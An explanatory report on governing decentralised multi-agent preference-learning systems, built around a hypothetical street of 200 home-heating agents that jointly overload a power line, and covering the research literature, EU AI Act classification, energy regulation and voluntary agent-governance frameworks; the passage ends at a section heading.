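# Governing multi-agent learning systems as they move from simulation into real use

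## What decentralised preference-learning agents are, and what changes when they leave the simulator

Multi-agent learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, train in a shared setting where each agent's results depend on what the others do. Each agent observes part of its surroundings and follows a policy, a learned rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Engineers have proposed such methods for traffic signals, vehicle fleets, factory lines and electricity grids. In decentralised preference learning, each agent decides from its own local information, without a central controller, and learns what to aim for from the choices people make, because nobody has written the goal down as a formula.

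In a hypothetical example of decentralised preference-learning agents, 200 homes share one local power line. An agent in each home controls 2 kW of electric heating that can run earlier or later in the day. It observes the indoor temperature, tomorrow's hourly electricity prices and the settings the household has chosen in the past, but it cannot observe the other 199 homes.

The standard mathematical description of such a setting is the Markov game. At each step, every agent receives a partial observation of the shared environment's state and picks an action. All the actions together determine, with some randomness, the next state and a reward for each agent, which is a number measuring how well the step went for that agent. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions, not on anything earlier. Training adjusts each agent's policy to increase its long-run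 total reward. Most of the difficulty arises because each agent's reward depends on every agent's actions, while the agent controls only its own.

In a cooperative game, all the agents share one reward. The invented homes are a harder case because each household has its own comfort and its own bill. *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that each have private weights on several goals. One agent's best policy then depends on preferences it cannot observe, because those preferences shape what the other agents do. The paper also claims to prove that the usual equilibrium concept for games with private information does not apply when agents know only the probability distribution of each other's preferences. This is hard to reconcile with textbook theory, in which the concept requires exactly such a known distribution. The dependence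 on hidden preferences is a practical problem whether or not that claim holds, and the paper's own method relies on a training phase in which a central program has access to every agent's preferences.

### Where the training happens, and whether it stops

Multi-agent systems are commonly trained centrally and run locally. During training, a central program has the full state of the environment and the actions of every agent. Afterwards, each agent runs alone on its own observations. Fully decentralised learning has no central program at any stage. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a fully decentralised method in *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each agent gathers recordings from its own neighbourhood in the network, some under the current policies and some under slightly altered ones, asks people which they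 prefer, and adjusts its policy accordingly. They found no existing distributed method to compare it with, so their baselines were a centralised preference learner and a distributed learner that receives true rewards.

A product described as "decentralised" may use either central training or fully decentralised learning, and an approver should ask which. Central training at least means that one developer has run all the agents together, which possibly nobody has done if the learning is fully decentralised.

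Agents also perform worse when they have only local information. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, trained pairs of language-model agents on several tasks, including one where the two had to issue software function calls in parallel. With one of their two training methods, agents that shared all their context got 38.5 per cent of those tasks right, compared with 22.7 per cent for agents with only local context. Training the local agents on comparisons with a centralised model's solutions lowered their score to 14.9 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the better solutions drawing on context that the local agents never had.

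Agents also differ in whether they keep learning after release. A frozen policy does not change in use, so the version that runs is the one testers examined. A policy that keeps learning drifts away from the tested version and changes the conditions for every other agent. The invented home agents could fall between the two, running a frozen policy that takes the household's estimated preferences as an input. Because those estimates would update every week, the agents' behaviour would change even though the policy stayed fixed.

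### Learning from choices

Preference learning starts from comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two outcomes than to put a number on either. Much of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a hidden score s and ties the chance of a choice to the scores:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)))

The odds of choosing A, P/(1 − P), therefore equal exp(s(A) − s(B)), and taking the logarithm gives the score difference:

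s(A) − s(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose one of the invented households chooses 10 times between a cooler, cheaper setting and a warmer, more expensive one, and picks the cooler one 7 times. The implied difference in preference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even split would give zero, and picking the cooler setting 9 times would give about 2.2.

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged. Scores from different homes therefore can't be compared without an assumption that links them. With only ten choices, the ordinary 95 per cent interval around the estimated difference of 0.85 runs from about −0.5 to 2.2. That range includes zero, so the household may have no preference.

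For an agent that acts over time, the two options are stretches of behaviour, and the score of each is the sum of the rewards at its steps. Training fits a reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, then trains a policy to earn a lot of that reward.

### How far the research has got

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, merged those two searches into one. In the kind of reinforcement learning they use, each estimate of the long-run worth of actions corresponds to exactly one reward function, so they fit that estimate directly to the comparisons. During training, a weighted sum combines the agents' local estimates into a team estimate. Each agent then learns its own policy by imitating recorded actions, with most weight on actions that score highly on the team estimate. The method uses central training with local execution and learns entirely from stored recordings.

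O-MAPL is furthest from real use in its training data. Bui and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of recordings for each task in MuJoCo, a simulator of jointed robots, and 2,000 for each battle in the video game StarCraft II. No human-labelled sets existed for multi-agent learning, so they produced one set of labels with a rule that preferred recordings from better-performing agents, and another with the language model GPT-4o. O-MAPL beat the alternatives on most tasks. With the rule-made labels, its win rate in StarCraft ranged from 4.5 per cent on one hard map to 93 per cent on another. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that they deal mainly with cooperative tasks and that the method needs a great many comparisons, which would be a problem if people had to supply them.

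A year later, there had been little progress on using human data. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, gave each agent its own "teacher", which judges only that agent's part in the work. The teachers were hand-written scoring rules, not people. Having one teacher per agent suits teams whose members do different jobs, and it is closer to the invented street, where each household teaches one agent. The method (MAGPIE) fits a Bradley-Terry reward model for each agent, adds the rewards together and trains the team centrally on the sum. Mu and colleagues tested it on three small tasks in a simulated world of moving particles, with two or three agents each, and on a phone production line with three agents. They describe the production line as a real-world industrial setting, but it is also a simulation. On these tasks, MAGPIE performed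 nearly as well as a standard method that had access to the true reward.

One of their theorems gives a guarantee that weakens as the number of agents grows. It shows that an agent could gain at most 2nε/(1 − γ) by changing only its own policy, where n is the number of agents, ε is the error in each learned reward and γ is the discount on future rewards. With their setting of γ = 0.99, that limit is 600ε for three agents and 40,000ε for two hundred. Because ε shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, keeping the three-agent limit on the invented street of two hundred households would take over 4,000 times as many comparisons from each household. This is a worst-case bound, and real performance may be far better.

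Human labels do exist in one neighbouring field. For *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026), Gao, Sheng and colleagues collected 57,239 preference pairs from eight software engineers, who steered language-model characters through simulated social events. But the engineers were told to judge whether a decision was competent and to leave out their own taste, which is different from judging what a household wants.

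None of these papers reports a public deployment, and very few systems combine several agents, local decisions and learning from people's choices. The closest real systems, which have only some of these features, are the learned speed-limit system on Interstate 24 near Nashville, pricing software, trading programs, driverless fleets and personal assistants. Evidence about governing preference learners has to come mostly from these systems.

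### Two hundred approvals and one overloaded line

On the invented street, the developer tests each agent before release to check that it keeps the home within the household's comfort range, lowers the bill and never draws more than 2 kW. All 200 agents pass. On the first cold night, they all receive the same prices and each moves its 2 kW to the same cheapest hour, putting 400 kW on a line rated for 250 kW.

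No agent has malfunctioned, and testing each one more carefully would not have caught the problem. One agent's 2 kW is 0.8 per cent of the line's rating, but the limit applies to the sum of all 200 agents' actions. Approving the agents one by one therefore does not test whether the line can carry their combined power.

Approving each agent separately can be sufficient if the limit is divided among them in advance. If no agent may ever draw more than 1.25 kW, 200 of them cannot exceed 250 kW (leaving aside the rest of the load in the homes). This wastes capacity, because the cap applies even on a night when only ten homes need heat. The cap also becomes too high when a 201st home joins the line. Any less wasteful scheme needs information about what the other agents are doing, so the whole group must be approved together.

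A proof that the agents reach equilibrium does not rule out a power cut either. Mu and colleagues show that their method leads to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. The overloaded street is a Nash equilibrium because a home that leaves the cheapest hour pays more, and its move only lowers the load from 400 kW to 398 kW, which is too little to prevent a power cut. They exclude such cases by assuming that an improvement for one agent never harms the common goal, but that assumption is false on this street.

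Something close to this has happened with real households. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, ran a randomised field experiment in the Canadian province of Alberta, in which some of 202 electric car owners earned a small reward for charging at home in off-peak hours. The owners shifted their charging, but this created new and larger "shadow peaks" of simultaneous charging. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026), a review and simulation study, reports that breaches of transformer capacity in off-peak hours rose by 133 per cent. Central management of the charging, the other arm of the experiment, halved the breaches. The cars and the charging were real, but the transformers were notional groups of ten cars, and no learning agents took part. The absence of learning agents makes the result more worrying, if anything, because software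 responds to a price more exactly than people with timers do.

Hirth nevertheless thinks that simulation studies have exaggerated these peaks. Of the 38 simulation studies of car charging in the review, 34 held the wholesale price fixed however many cars charged at once. In reality, a large fleet charging in the cheapest hour pushes up that hour's price, and the charging spreads out. When half of 100 simulated German households had cars that followed prices, the local peak rose by 260 per cent with fixed prices and by 5 per cent with responsive ones, after an adjustment for the extra electricity the cars use. Hirth's *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) reports that home batteries raised the peak by 83 per cent with fixed prices and lowered it by 6 per cent with responsive ones.

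So a simulator can also exaggerate a danger. But the correction works only where similar fleets are charging all over the country, because 400 kW on one street is too little to move a national price. When Hirth cut the national fleet to a quarter but kept the same number of cars on the local grid, the local peak rose by 78 per cent even with responsive prices. A companion paper, *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks in the local grid* (2026), explains why. Flexible devices fill a dip in national demand as water fills a trough. If both sides of the trough rise by r gigawatts per hour, water of depth h has a surface 2h/r hours wide and an area of h²/r. That area equals E, the total energy the devices take in, so the depth is √(rE). A local grid with a share s of the national total then has a charging peak of s√(rE). For a given national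 total, a street with twice the share has twice the peak. A supplier who signs up a whole neighbourhood at once raises s there, but no test of a single agent includes s.

Regulators have occasionally written rules for individual devices to manage their combined effect. In Great Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require a home charger to start after a random delay of up to 600 seconds, which the owner can cancel. The delay is useful only when there are many chargers, because it makes their combined load rise gradually instead of jumping. It would not be enough on the invented street, because if all 200 agents start within the first ten minutes and each heats for a full hour, they still all run together for fifty minutes.

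### What the simulator supplied

The simulation gap is the difference between how agents behave in the simulator and in the real setting. Part of it comes from inaccurate numbers, such as simulated prices that don't respond to a fleet, and developers often speak as if that were the whole problem. But developers also have several conveniences in a simulator that they lose in real use, however accurate the simulator's numbers become.

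The most obvious change is the loss of resets. In the main experiment by Dai and colleagues, four agents learned to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid, and the settings specified 500 trial runs and 1,000 preference signals for each policy update. Performance improved as either number increased. On a real street, with one trial each evening, the 500 trials for a single update would take more than sixteen months, and the weather would vary between trials.

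The other agents that an agent interacts with can also change once it leaves the simulator. In training, each of them is a program the developer picked, and it usually learns in the same run. On the invented street, a household can change supplier, and one of the 200 agents then follows a policy that the original developer has never tested against. The results of the joint test no longer describe the street, even though the other 199 agents are unchanged.

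Preference labelling can depend on complete logs, which may be unavailable once agents leave the simulator. When Bui and colleagues had GPT-4o label the StarCraft recordings, the instructions listed the units' health, shields and position, read directly from the game. They could not extract comparable descriptions from MuJoCo, so they did not produce labels of this kind for it. On the street, the comfort data are held in 200 separate homes, and the network operator holds the data on the line's load. If several companies supply the agents, there may be no one who can assemble a full record of the night the line overloaded.

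The simulated worlds also contain only the agents and their task. In the safety version of Dai and colleagues' grid, two agents that land on the same square lose some reward and carry on. A clinic at the far end of the invented line would have no agent and would have made none of the choices from which the agents learned, but it would still lose power along with everyone else.

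## Working out who governs the agents and which rules apply

Before approving the agents on the invented street, the approver has to establish who could prevent an overload and whether the law requires anyone to do so. They should first define the boundary of the system, then list who controls each agent, then identify what authority the agents have in common, and only then look up the law for that use. The law comes last because most AI rules attach duties to "a system", and with 200 agents on one line it is not obvious whether there is one system or 200.

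### Where the system ends

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define a multi-agent system as one with more than one agent, where the agents can affect one another's actions or knowledge. Their examples of links between agents are messages, calls from one program to another, and shared files. They wrote the report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government's industry department.

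The invented street fits this definition badly. The home agents load the same power line, but they exchange nothing and cannot observe one another, so no agent changes what another does or knows until the power fails. The Markov game is a better guide here because it includes an agent within the boundary if its actions change the results for the others, whether or not they can detect it. In practice, this means looking for a shared resource that can run out, such as line capacity or road space, and including everything that uses it.

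The boundary also depends on the hazard. For an overload, it includes the 200 agents, any other large loads on the line, the line's fuse, and the clinic, which has no agent but would lose power. For effects on the electricity price, it includes every similar device in the country, as in Hirth's simulations. The approver can't approve a whole national market but can at least record which boundary the tests covered.

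For each agent inside the boundary, the list should record who developed it, who can change its policy, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows and who holds its logs. On the street, the supplier can update or stop the agents, and each household sets its own comfort range. The network operator owns the line and holds the data on its load, but it cannot instruct any of the agents. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions and for the guardrails that constrain it. All 200 agents on the street could meet that standard and there could still be nobody with both the duty to protect the line and the means to do it.

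### Singular, federated or open

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions and controls the medium in which they operate. Under federated governance, several organisations follow shared rules that they negotiated or accepted from a mediating party such as a marketplace. Open environments have no central authority, so each participant has to verify what it can about the others and contain the risk from what it cannot verify. Common standards exist there only where participants choose to adopt them.

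Because the minimum determines the tier, one outsider is enough to change it. If 199 homes stay with one supplier and one household moves to a company that shares no rules with it, the street is under open governance. The change of tier is justified even though 2 kW has little effect on tonight's load, because the first supplier can no longer promise anything about the whole street, and the next household can also switch without its permission. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a new tier through its own deployment decisions, but here the customers' decisions move the supplier into one.

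Even with one supplier, governance of the street is not fully singular, because the supplier does not control the line. The supplier would need an agreement with the network operator, which would introduce a small amount of federated governance. If the operator imposed the same condition on every supplier, such as the cap of 1.25 kW per home, governance would remain federated however often households switched suppliers.

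The closest real systems fall into different tiers. A road authority that runs all the speed-limit agents on a motorway has singular governance, although the drivers who respond to the signs are outside its control. Trading programs on an exchange are federated, since the exchange sets rules for all its members. Pricing software used by rival shops usually operates in an open environment. The rivals cannot simply agree on shared rules, because an agreement about prices may break competition law.

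### Four practices that come under strain

Reid and colleagues pick out four governance practices that become harder when agents interact: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation.

Attribution means working out which agents, and which people or organisations behind them, caused an outcome. Good records are usually enough to do this when there is only one agent. On the overloaded night, 200 agents each drew 2 kW from a line that could supply only 125 of them. The records could not show which 75 were the excess, because all 200 started in the same hour for the same reason.

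Authorisation means ensuring that each agent acts under a mandate from its principal, the person or organisation it works for. Reid and colleagues worry mostly about agents that create further agents and pass on too much authority. The home agents never do this, but they have a different authorisation problem. Each household can authorise 2 kW of heating in its own home, but 200 of these mandates together do not give the agents permission to put 400 kW on the line.

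Oversight means that the people responsible can see what the agents are doing, understand it and intervene. If each home agent plans 24 hours ahead, the street produces 4,800 hourly decisions a day. A reviewer could read all of them and find nothing wrong, but would see the problem at once in the 24 hourly totals. Choosing the right quantity to watch would therefore help more than adding reviewers.

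Evaluation means establishing that the agents and the system they form are fit for purpose, both before release and throughout their use. Reid and colleagues also warn that when an organisation runs many copies of one agent, a single flaw can make them all fail in the same way at once. The street is a harder case because its identical agents overloaded the line even though none of them was flawed.

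All of this guidance is for agents built on large language models. Reid and colleagues say only that their framework may extend to narrower reinforcement learning. Their practical evidence is thin even for language-model agents, because the companies they consulted in 2026 rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. They also leave out direct dealings between consumers' agents, which are close to what happens on the invented street.

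The tiers probably carry over best, because they depend on who has authority over the agents and not on how the agents compute. Advice about misread messages, for example, doesn't apply to agents that don't send messages. Someone borrowing the framework for a preference learner should keep the questions about control and check whether each technical remedy applies.

### The EU AI Act: one system or many

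The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and places its strictest duties, short of outright bans, on high-risk systems. How it applies to multi-agent systems depends heavily on two documents from 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, give worked examples. The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The target for adopting them is the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines*, an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

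The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. It adds that such a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because adaptiveness is optional, the definition covers both a home agent with a frozen policy and one that learns every night, so a supplier cannot leave the Act's scope by switching off learning. The duties relevant to learning come from Articles 15, 43 and 72, not from the definition, and they matter once the agents are running.

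The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Anyone who uses the system under their own authority is a deployer, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The 200 households are therefore not deployers, even though the agents learn from their choices. An energy supplier that operates the agents as part of its service is a deployer, and it is also the provider if it had them built and offers them under its own name.

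According to the European Commission, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

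These duties apply along a supply chain, from the maker of a component to the company that uses the finished system. The two suppliers whose agents share a power line are in different chains. The rules on changing roles do not require either supplier to tell the other how its agents behave.

In its draft, the European Commission says that AI systems should be classified together when they form part of a larger system and their joint purpose or outputs materially influence an individual decision. The same applies to agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The Commission wants to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts.

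The home agents on the street do not coordinate, and nobody intended their joint effect. A road authority, by contrast, installs its speed-limit agents together to produce one pattern of speeds along the road. Under the Commission's principle, the speed-limit agents would probably count as one system and the home agents as 200 separate systems.

### Two routes to high risk

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The first category covers AI that is itself a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if the product must also undergo an outside safety assessment. The second covers a closed list of uses in Annex III, including safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

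Both the product route and the infrastructure entry therefore depend on the meaning of "safety component". Under the European Union's definition, as amended in July, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or aspects of performance unrelated to safety does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

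The Commission's draft adds two restrictions for infrastructure. The component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and its user must be an organisation that an EU member state has identified as a critical entity under a separate directive. A critical entity does not have to tell its suppliers that it has this status. The Commission suggests that the entity can instead use its tender documents to require compliance with the high-risk rules, so an approver at a network operator or road authority should check the tender early.

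Having a person approve the system's decisions does not change its classification. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people. EU data protection law counts automated analysis of someone's personal preferences as profiling, so an agent that learns what one household likes is unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

### Classifying the home agents

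The product route probably does not cover the hypothetical home agents. In its draft, the European Commission considers a very similar case, an AI system that schedules heating around a household's habits to save energy. Such a system is not a safety component if its failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills. An agent that could leave a frail person without heat on a freezing night might not meet that condition. Even then, the product route would apply only if the heater fell under one of the listed product laws and required an outside assessment for health or safety reasons. A wireless connection brings a heater under the radio-equipment law, but an assessment concerned only with radio interference does not count.

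The Annex III route comes closer to covering the home agents. The Commission counts demand response (shifting consumption in reaction to prices or grid needs) and aggregation (combining many small customers' flexibility) as part of electricity supply, so a company doing either could be a critical entity. But the home agents are meant to provide comfort and lower bills, and the draft excludes systems that merely optimise.

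In one of the Commission's examples, which closely resembles the overloaded street, an AI system forecasts imbalances on the grid and market participants act on the forecasts. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead them, affect the stability of the grid and disrupt supply. It still classifies the system as not high-risk, because there is no direct link between the system and the harm. Harm in multi-agent systems commonly arises through other parties' reactions, so a test that requires a direct link will tend to miss it.

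Article 6(1b), which the July amendment added, supports the opposite view. It covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if the system has no protective purpose. One faulty home agent adds at most 2 kW and cannot overload the line, but a faulty update sent to all 200 could overload it and cut power to the clinic. The classification therefore depends on whether the boundary drawn at the start defines the fleet as one system, whose failure would be dangerous, or as 200 systems, none of which would be dangerous if it failed alone. The Commission's draft, which predates the final amendment, does not resolve this.

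The home agents are probably not high-risk, because the ordinary overload involved no malfunction and the supplier may not be a critical entity. But if the supplier coordinated the agents to protect the line and advertised this, the fleet would have a joint purpose and a safety purpose, since advertising and instructions count as evidence of intended purpose. A critical entity using the fleet could then be operating a high-risk system, although under the Commission's draft the provider would also take account of any backup, such as a fuse, that protected the line independently. A supplier that ignored the line would face lighter duties than one that tried to protect it, so an approver should not take "not high-risk" to mean that the street is safe.

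### Classifying a motorway speed controller

Suppose a road authority in the EU installs agents along a motorway, and each agent reads local traffic and sets the speed limit on the nearest sign. The Commission's draft does not mention variable speed limits, but it includes two other traffic examples. AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights is high-risk, while AI that analyses traffic to help improve its flow is not, provided it does not directly trigger changes in traffic management.

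The speed controller resembles the traffic lights because its output changes what drivers must do. A limit that drops sharply from one sign to the next could cause a collision, so the part of the definition concerned with dangerous failures would apply even if the authority only wants smoother traffic. If the authority is a critical entity, the controller is probably high-risk. A fixed rule limiting how much the speed limit can change between signs would make the controller safer, but would not necessarily settle its classification. The controller's provider, supervised by the market surveillance authorities, would have to judge whether the rule prevents the harm by itself.

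*Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, by ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, also gives traffic management infrastructure as an example of an Annex III system. It is a general reading of the law and does not discuss speed control.

A high-risk classification would not necessarily require an outside assessment. The amending regulation lists the kinds of AI for which assessment bodies can seek authorisation, with separate codes for systems that learn from their environment and for agentic AI. Among the Annex III uses, however, the list currently covers only biometric systems, so the speed controller's provider would assess its own product. An authority that wants independent evidence about the agents' joint behaviour has to ask for it in the contract.

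### Dates, and systems already running

The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the European Union postponed them when technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, a delay of sixteen months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of a year. The earlier date would apply to the motorway controller. Factory machinery, another proposed use of multi-agent learning, is moving to its own product law, which must include corresponding AI requirements by August 2028.

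Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk requirements until their design changes significantly. If a public authority is the intended user, the provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A road authority could therefore run an older speed controller until then without meeting the requirements, as long as its design did not change significantly. The Commission's draft still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for this exemption, but the amended Act ties the cut-off to the new dates.

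The exemption fits multi-agent systems awkwardly. The European Union explains that once one unit of a given type and model is lawfully on the market, later units of the same design share the exemption. This is reasonable for a product that works alone. But if the invented fleet were high-risk, a supplier could install ten agents before the deadline and another 190 afterwards without changing their design, even though the tenth agent would be harmless to the line and the two-hundredth would not. The amendment also does not settle whether a policy that keeps learning undergoes a "significant change" in design.

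### Energy rules that already deal with groups

Some energy rules deal with combined effects more directly than the AI Act does. In the United States, Order 2222 of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (2020) requires regional grid operators to let groups of small devices sell into wholesale electricity markets as a single participant. A group can be as small as 100 kW, so the invented fleet would be large enough. The order also gives the local network company up to 60 days to review whether the devices would endanger its network. This review is very nearly the joint approval that the street needed, but it applies only if somebody sells the group's flexibility, and the invented homes only respond to prices.

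In Great Britain, the 2021 charge point regulations apply to each charger separately, while the Energy Act 2023 provides for the licensing of companies that control household electrical load remotely. A licence could set conditions for a company's whole fleet of chargers, but several licensed companies operating on one street would still need a common limit.

Neither country's energy rules depend on whether the software learns. An approver who searched only for AI law would miss them.

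### Voluntary frameworks for agents

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's powers before release, make named people accountable, apply technical controls and inform users of their own responsibilities. It also recommends testing agents together as well as individually. Reid and colleagues nevertheless list it as guidance for single agents, and it is written for language-model agents inside an organisation's own processes. Its advice on limiting powers would suit the invented street well. For example, each agent could have a hard 2 kW limit, though this should not be mistaken for a limit on the group.

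NIST, the US standards agency, published a general AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and opened an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative concerns security, identity and how different companies' agents can work together. Agreed ways of identifying agents would make it easier to find out whose agents were on a line or in a market, but would not show how those agents respond to one another. The older framework is more useful for a system that keeps learning, since it advises organisations to monitor AI in use and to plan for more frequent maintenance as data and models drift.

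A memo from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, deals with interaction between different organisations' agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, a summary from September 2026, it calls for action in five areas:

- identifying agents, through standard IDs and registries
- evaluating how they behave with other systems, including whether they come into conflict or collude
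- monitoring them continuously, with automatic containment
- reporting incidents before they spread
- encouraging responsible behaviour through liability, insurance and procurement standards

Somebody still has to build most of these, so an approver cannot use the memo as a checklist. Procurement is the exception, because a public body buying a multi-agent system can make joint testing and access to logs conditions of the purchase without waiting for new institutions.

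The table compares these measures. For voluntary frameworks, the last column gives the date of publication.

| Measure | Status | Regulated or advised unit | Interaction between systems | Continued learning | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding | An AI system, through its provider and deployer | Resilience to errors arising from other systems; analysis of interaction where relevant | Within the definition, with further rules on feedback and later changes | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
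| US Order 2222 | Binding on regional grid operators | A group of devices that sells as one | Review of the group's effect on the local network | No specific rule | 2020; start dates vary by region |
| British charge point regulations | Binding | One charger | Random delay to spread out the load | No specific rule | June 2022 |
| Reid and colleagues, for Australia | Voluntary | A group of interacting agents | Main subject | Evaluation throughout use | August 2026 |
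| Singapore's agentic framework | Voluntary | An organisation's agents | Testing agents singly and together | Monitoring and testing after release | January 2026 |
| NIST framework and agent initiative | Voluntary | An AI system; standards for agents | Work on identity and interoperability | Monitoring and maintenance for drift | 2023 and February 2026 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and Brookings memo | Voluntary | Agents from different organisations | Main subject | Continuous monitoring | September 2026 |

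For the invented street, the most useful next step would be an agreement between the supplier and the network operator. It should limit the agents' combined load, give the operator a way to enforce that limit, and require a new joint test when the number of agents or suppliers changes. The operator would need the same terms from every other supplier on the line. If it cannot legally impose them, a household could take its agent outside the agreement by changing supplier, so approval should depend on the line being able to cope with that.

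## Reviewing whose preferences the agents learn and how conflicts are settled

An agreed limit on the line's load settles how much heating can run at once, but not which of the invented homes must wait. If the agents' inferences about each household help to determine that, a reviewer should examine those inferences before release and get written answers to these questions:

- Whose choices did the developer record, and under what conditions?
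- Who will feel the effects without having made any of those choices?
- What happens when users want incompatible things?
- How can a person see, correct or withdraw what an agent has inferred?

Recorded choices rarely represent everyone in a home. A thermostat records only the choices of people who adjust it, which may leave out a child, a lodger or anyone who finds the app confusing. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that a trained model's behaviour depends on who gives the feedback and how developers handle disagreement among them.

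The agents cannot learn from household data, however much they have, that the clinic on the line needs power at 3 a.m., so somebody has to write down a fixed limit that protects it. Households may also have wishes about one another, which *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, calls "nosy preferences". One household might want the clinic protected and another might want a neighbour's hot tub switched off, so the reviewer should ask which of these wishes, if any, the agents count.

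### Records of good behaviour are not enough

Developers tend to record systems that work. These recordings can be enough for a single agent, because a cautious learner can stay close to the good behaviour in its data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that they are not enough to learn a Nash equilibrium among several agents. A Nash equilibrium depends on what each agent would get if it alone changed its behaviour, and recordings in which every agent behaves well contain no such changes.

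The proof uses two small games. Two agents each choose left or right, and whatever the first gains, the second loses. The data contain only the outcomes in which both agents made the same choice.

| First agent | Second agent | In the data? | First agent's payoff in game 1 | First agent's payoff in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | Right | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
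| Left | Right | No | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Left | No | 0 | 1 |

In game 1 the equilibrium is for both agents to choose left. If the first agent alone switches to right, its payoff falls to 0. If the second alone switches, it loses and the first agent's payoff rises to 1. In game 2 the equilibrium is for both to choose right, for the same reasons. Both recorded outcomes are worth 0.5 in both games, so comparisons between them split evenly however many people make them, and no algorithm can determine from these data which game the agents are playing. Comparisons that include either of the missing outcomes would distinguish the two games.

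Zhang and colleagues also proved that it is enough for the data to cover the equilibrium and every departure from it by one agent. If each of the 200 agents on the invented street picks one of 24 starting hours, there are 24²⁰⁰ joint plans, or about 10²⁷⁶, but the equilibrium and all the single-agent departures from it come to only 1 + 200 × 23 = 4,601. Some of these departures would be recorded when a household overrides its agent for an evening, so a developer who deletes those evenings as noise removes data that the theorem requires.

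The same paper tested the idea in simulation, with labels generated from the true scores. In Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, training on 960 recordings of expert play led to a score of 3. Replacing a quarter of them with random play raised it to 35. When another quarter showed an expert with a weaker partner, the score was 222. One explanation is that a reward model trained only on experts can learn to reward their habits, such as a usual opening move, instead of what makes the play good. But in a chasing game that needs precise movement, the share of expert recordings mattered more, and with a different learning algorithm the same Overcooked mixture scored zero.

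Observing one home change its behavior alone would still not have revealed the overload on the street, because one home barely affects the load. A reviewer should therefore also ask for records in which many agents change their behavior at once, as they do when they all receive the same price.

### What pooling does to disagreement

A supplier can learn little about one household from ten choices, so it will be tempted to pool the choices of all 200 and start every agent from a common model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the effects of such pooling. If a Bradley-Terry model has unlimited comparisons and can give each option any score, it ranks the options by the Borda rule, a voting method that scores each option by the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

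The reason is short. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each option y equals the observed one:

Borda(y) = average over alternatives z of 1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y)))

The right-hand side always rises with the learned score r(y), so the two rankings must agree.

This rule counts how many people prefer an option and mostly ignores how strongly they prefer it. An even split between a warm evening and a cool one could mean that nobody on the street minds, or that either choice would make half the households miserable. Halpern and colleagues report that a developer cannot distinguish these cases from one comparison per person but can from two, under mild conditions. To do so, the developer has to keep each person's answers linked, at least under a pseudonym. Removing all identifiers would protect privacy, but the developer could no longer tell whether there was a serious conflict.

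### Three households and one boiler

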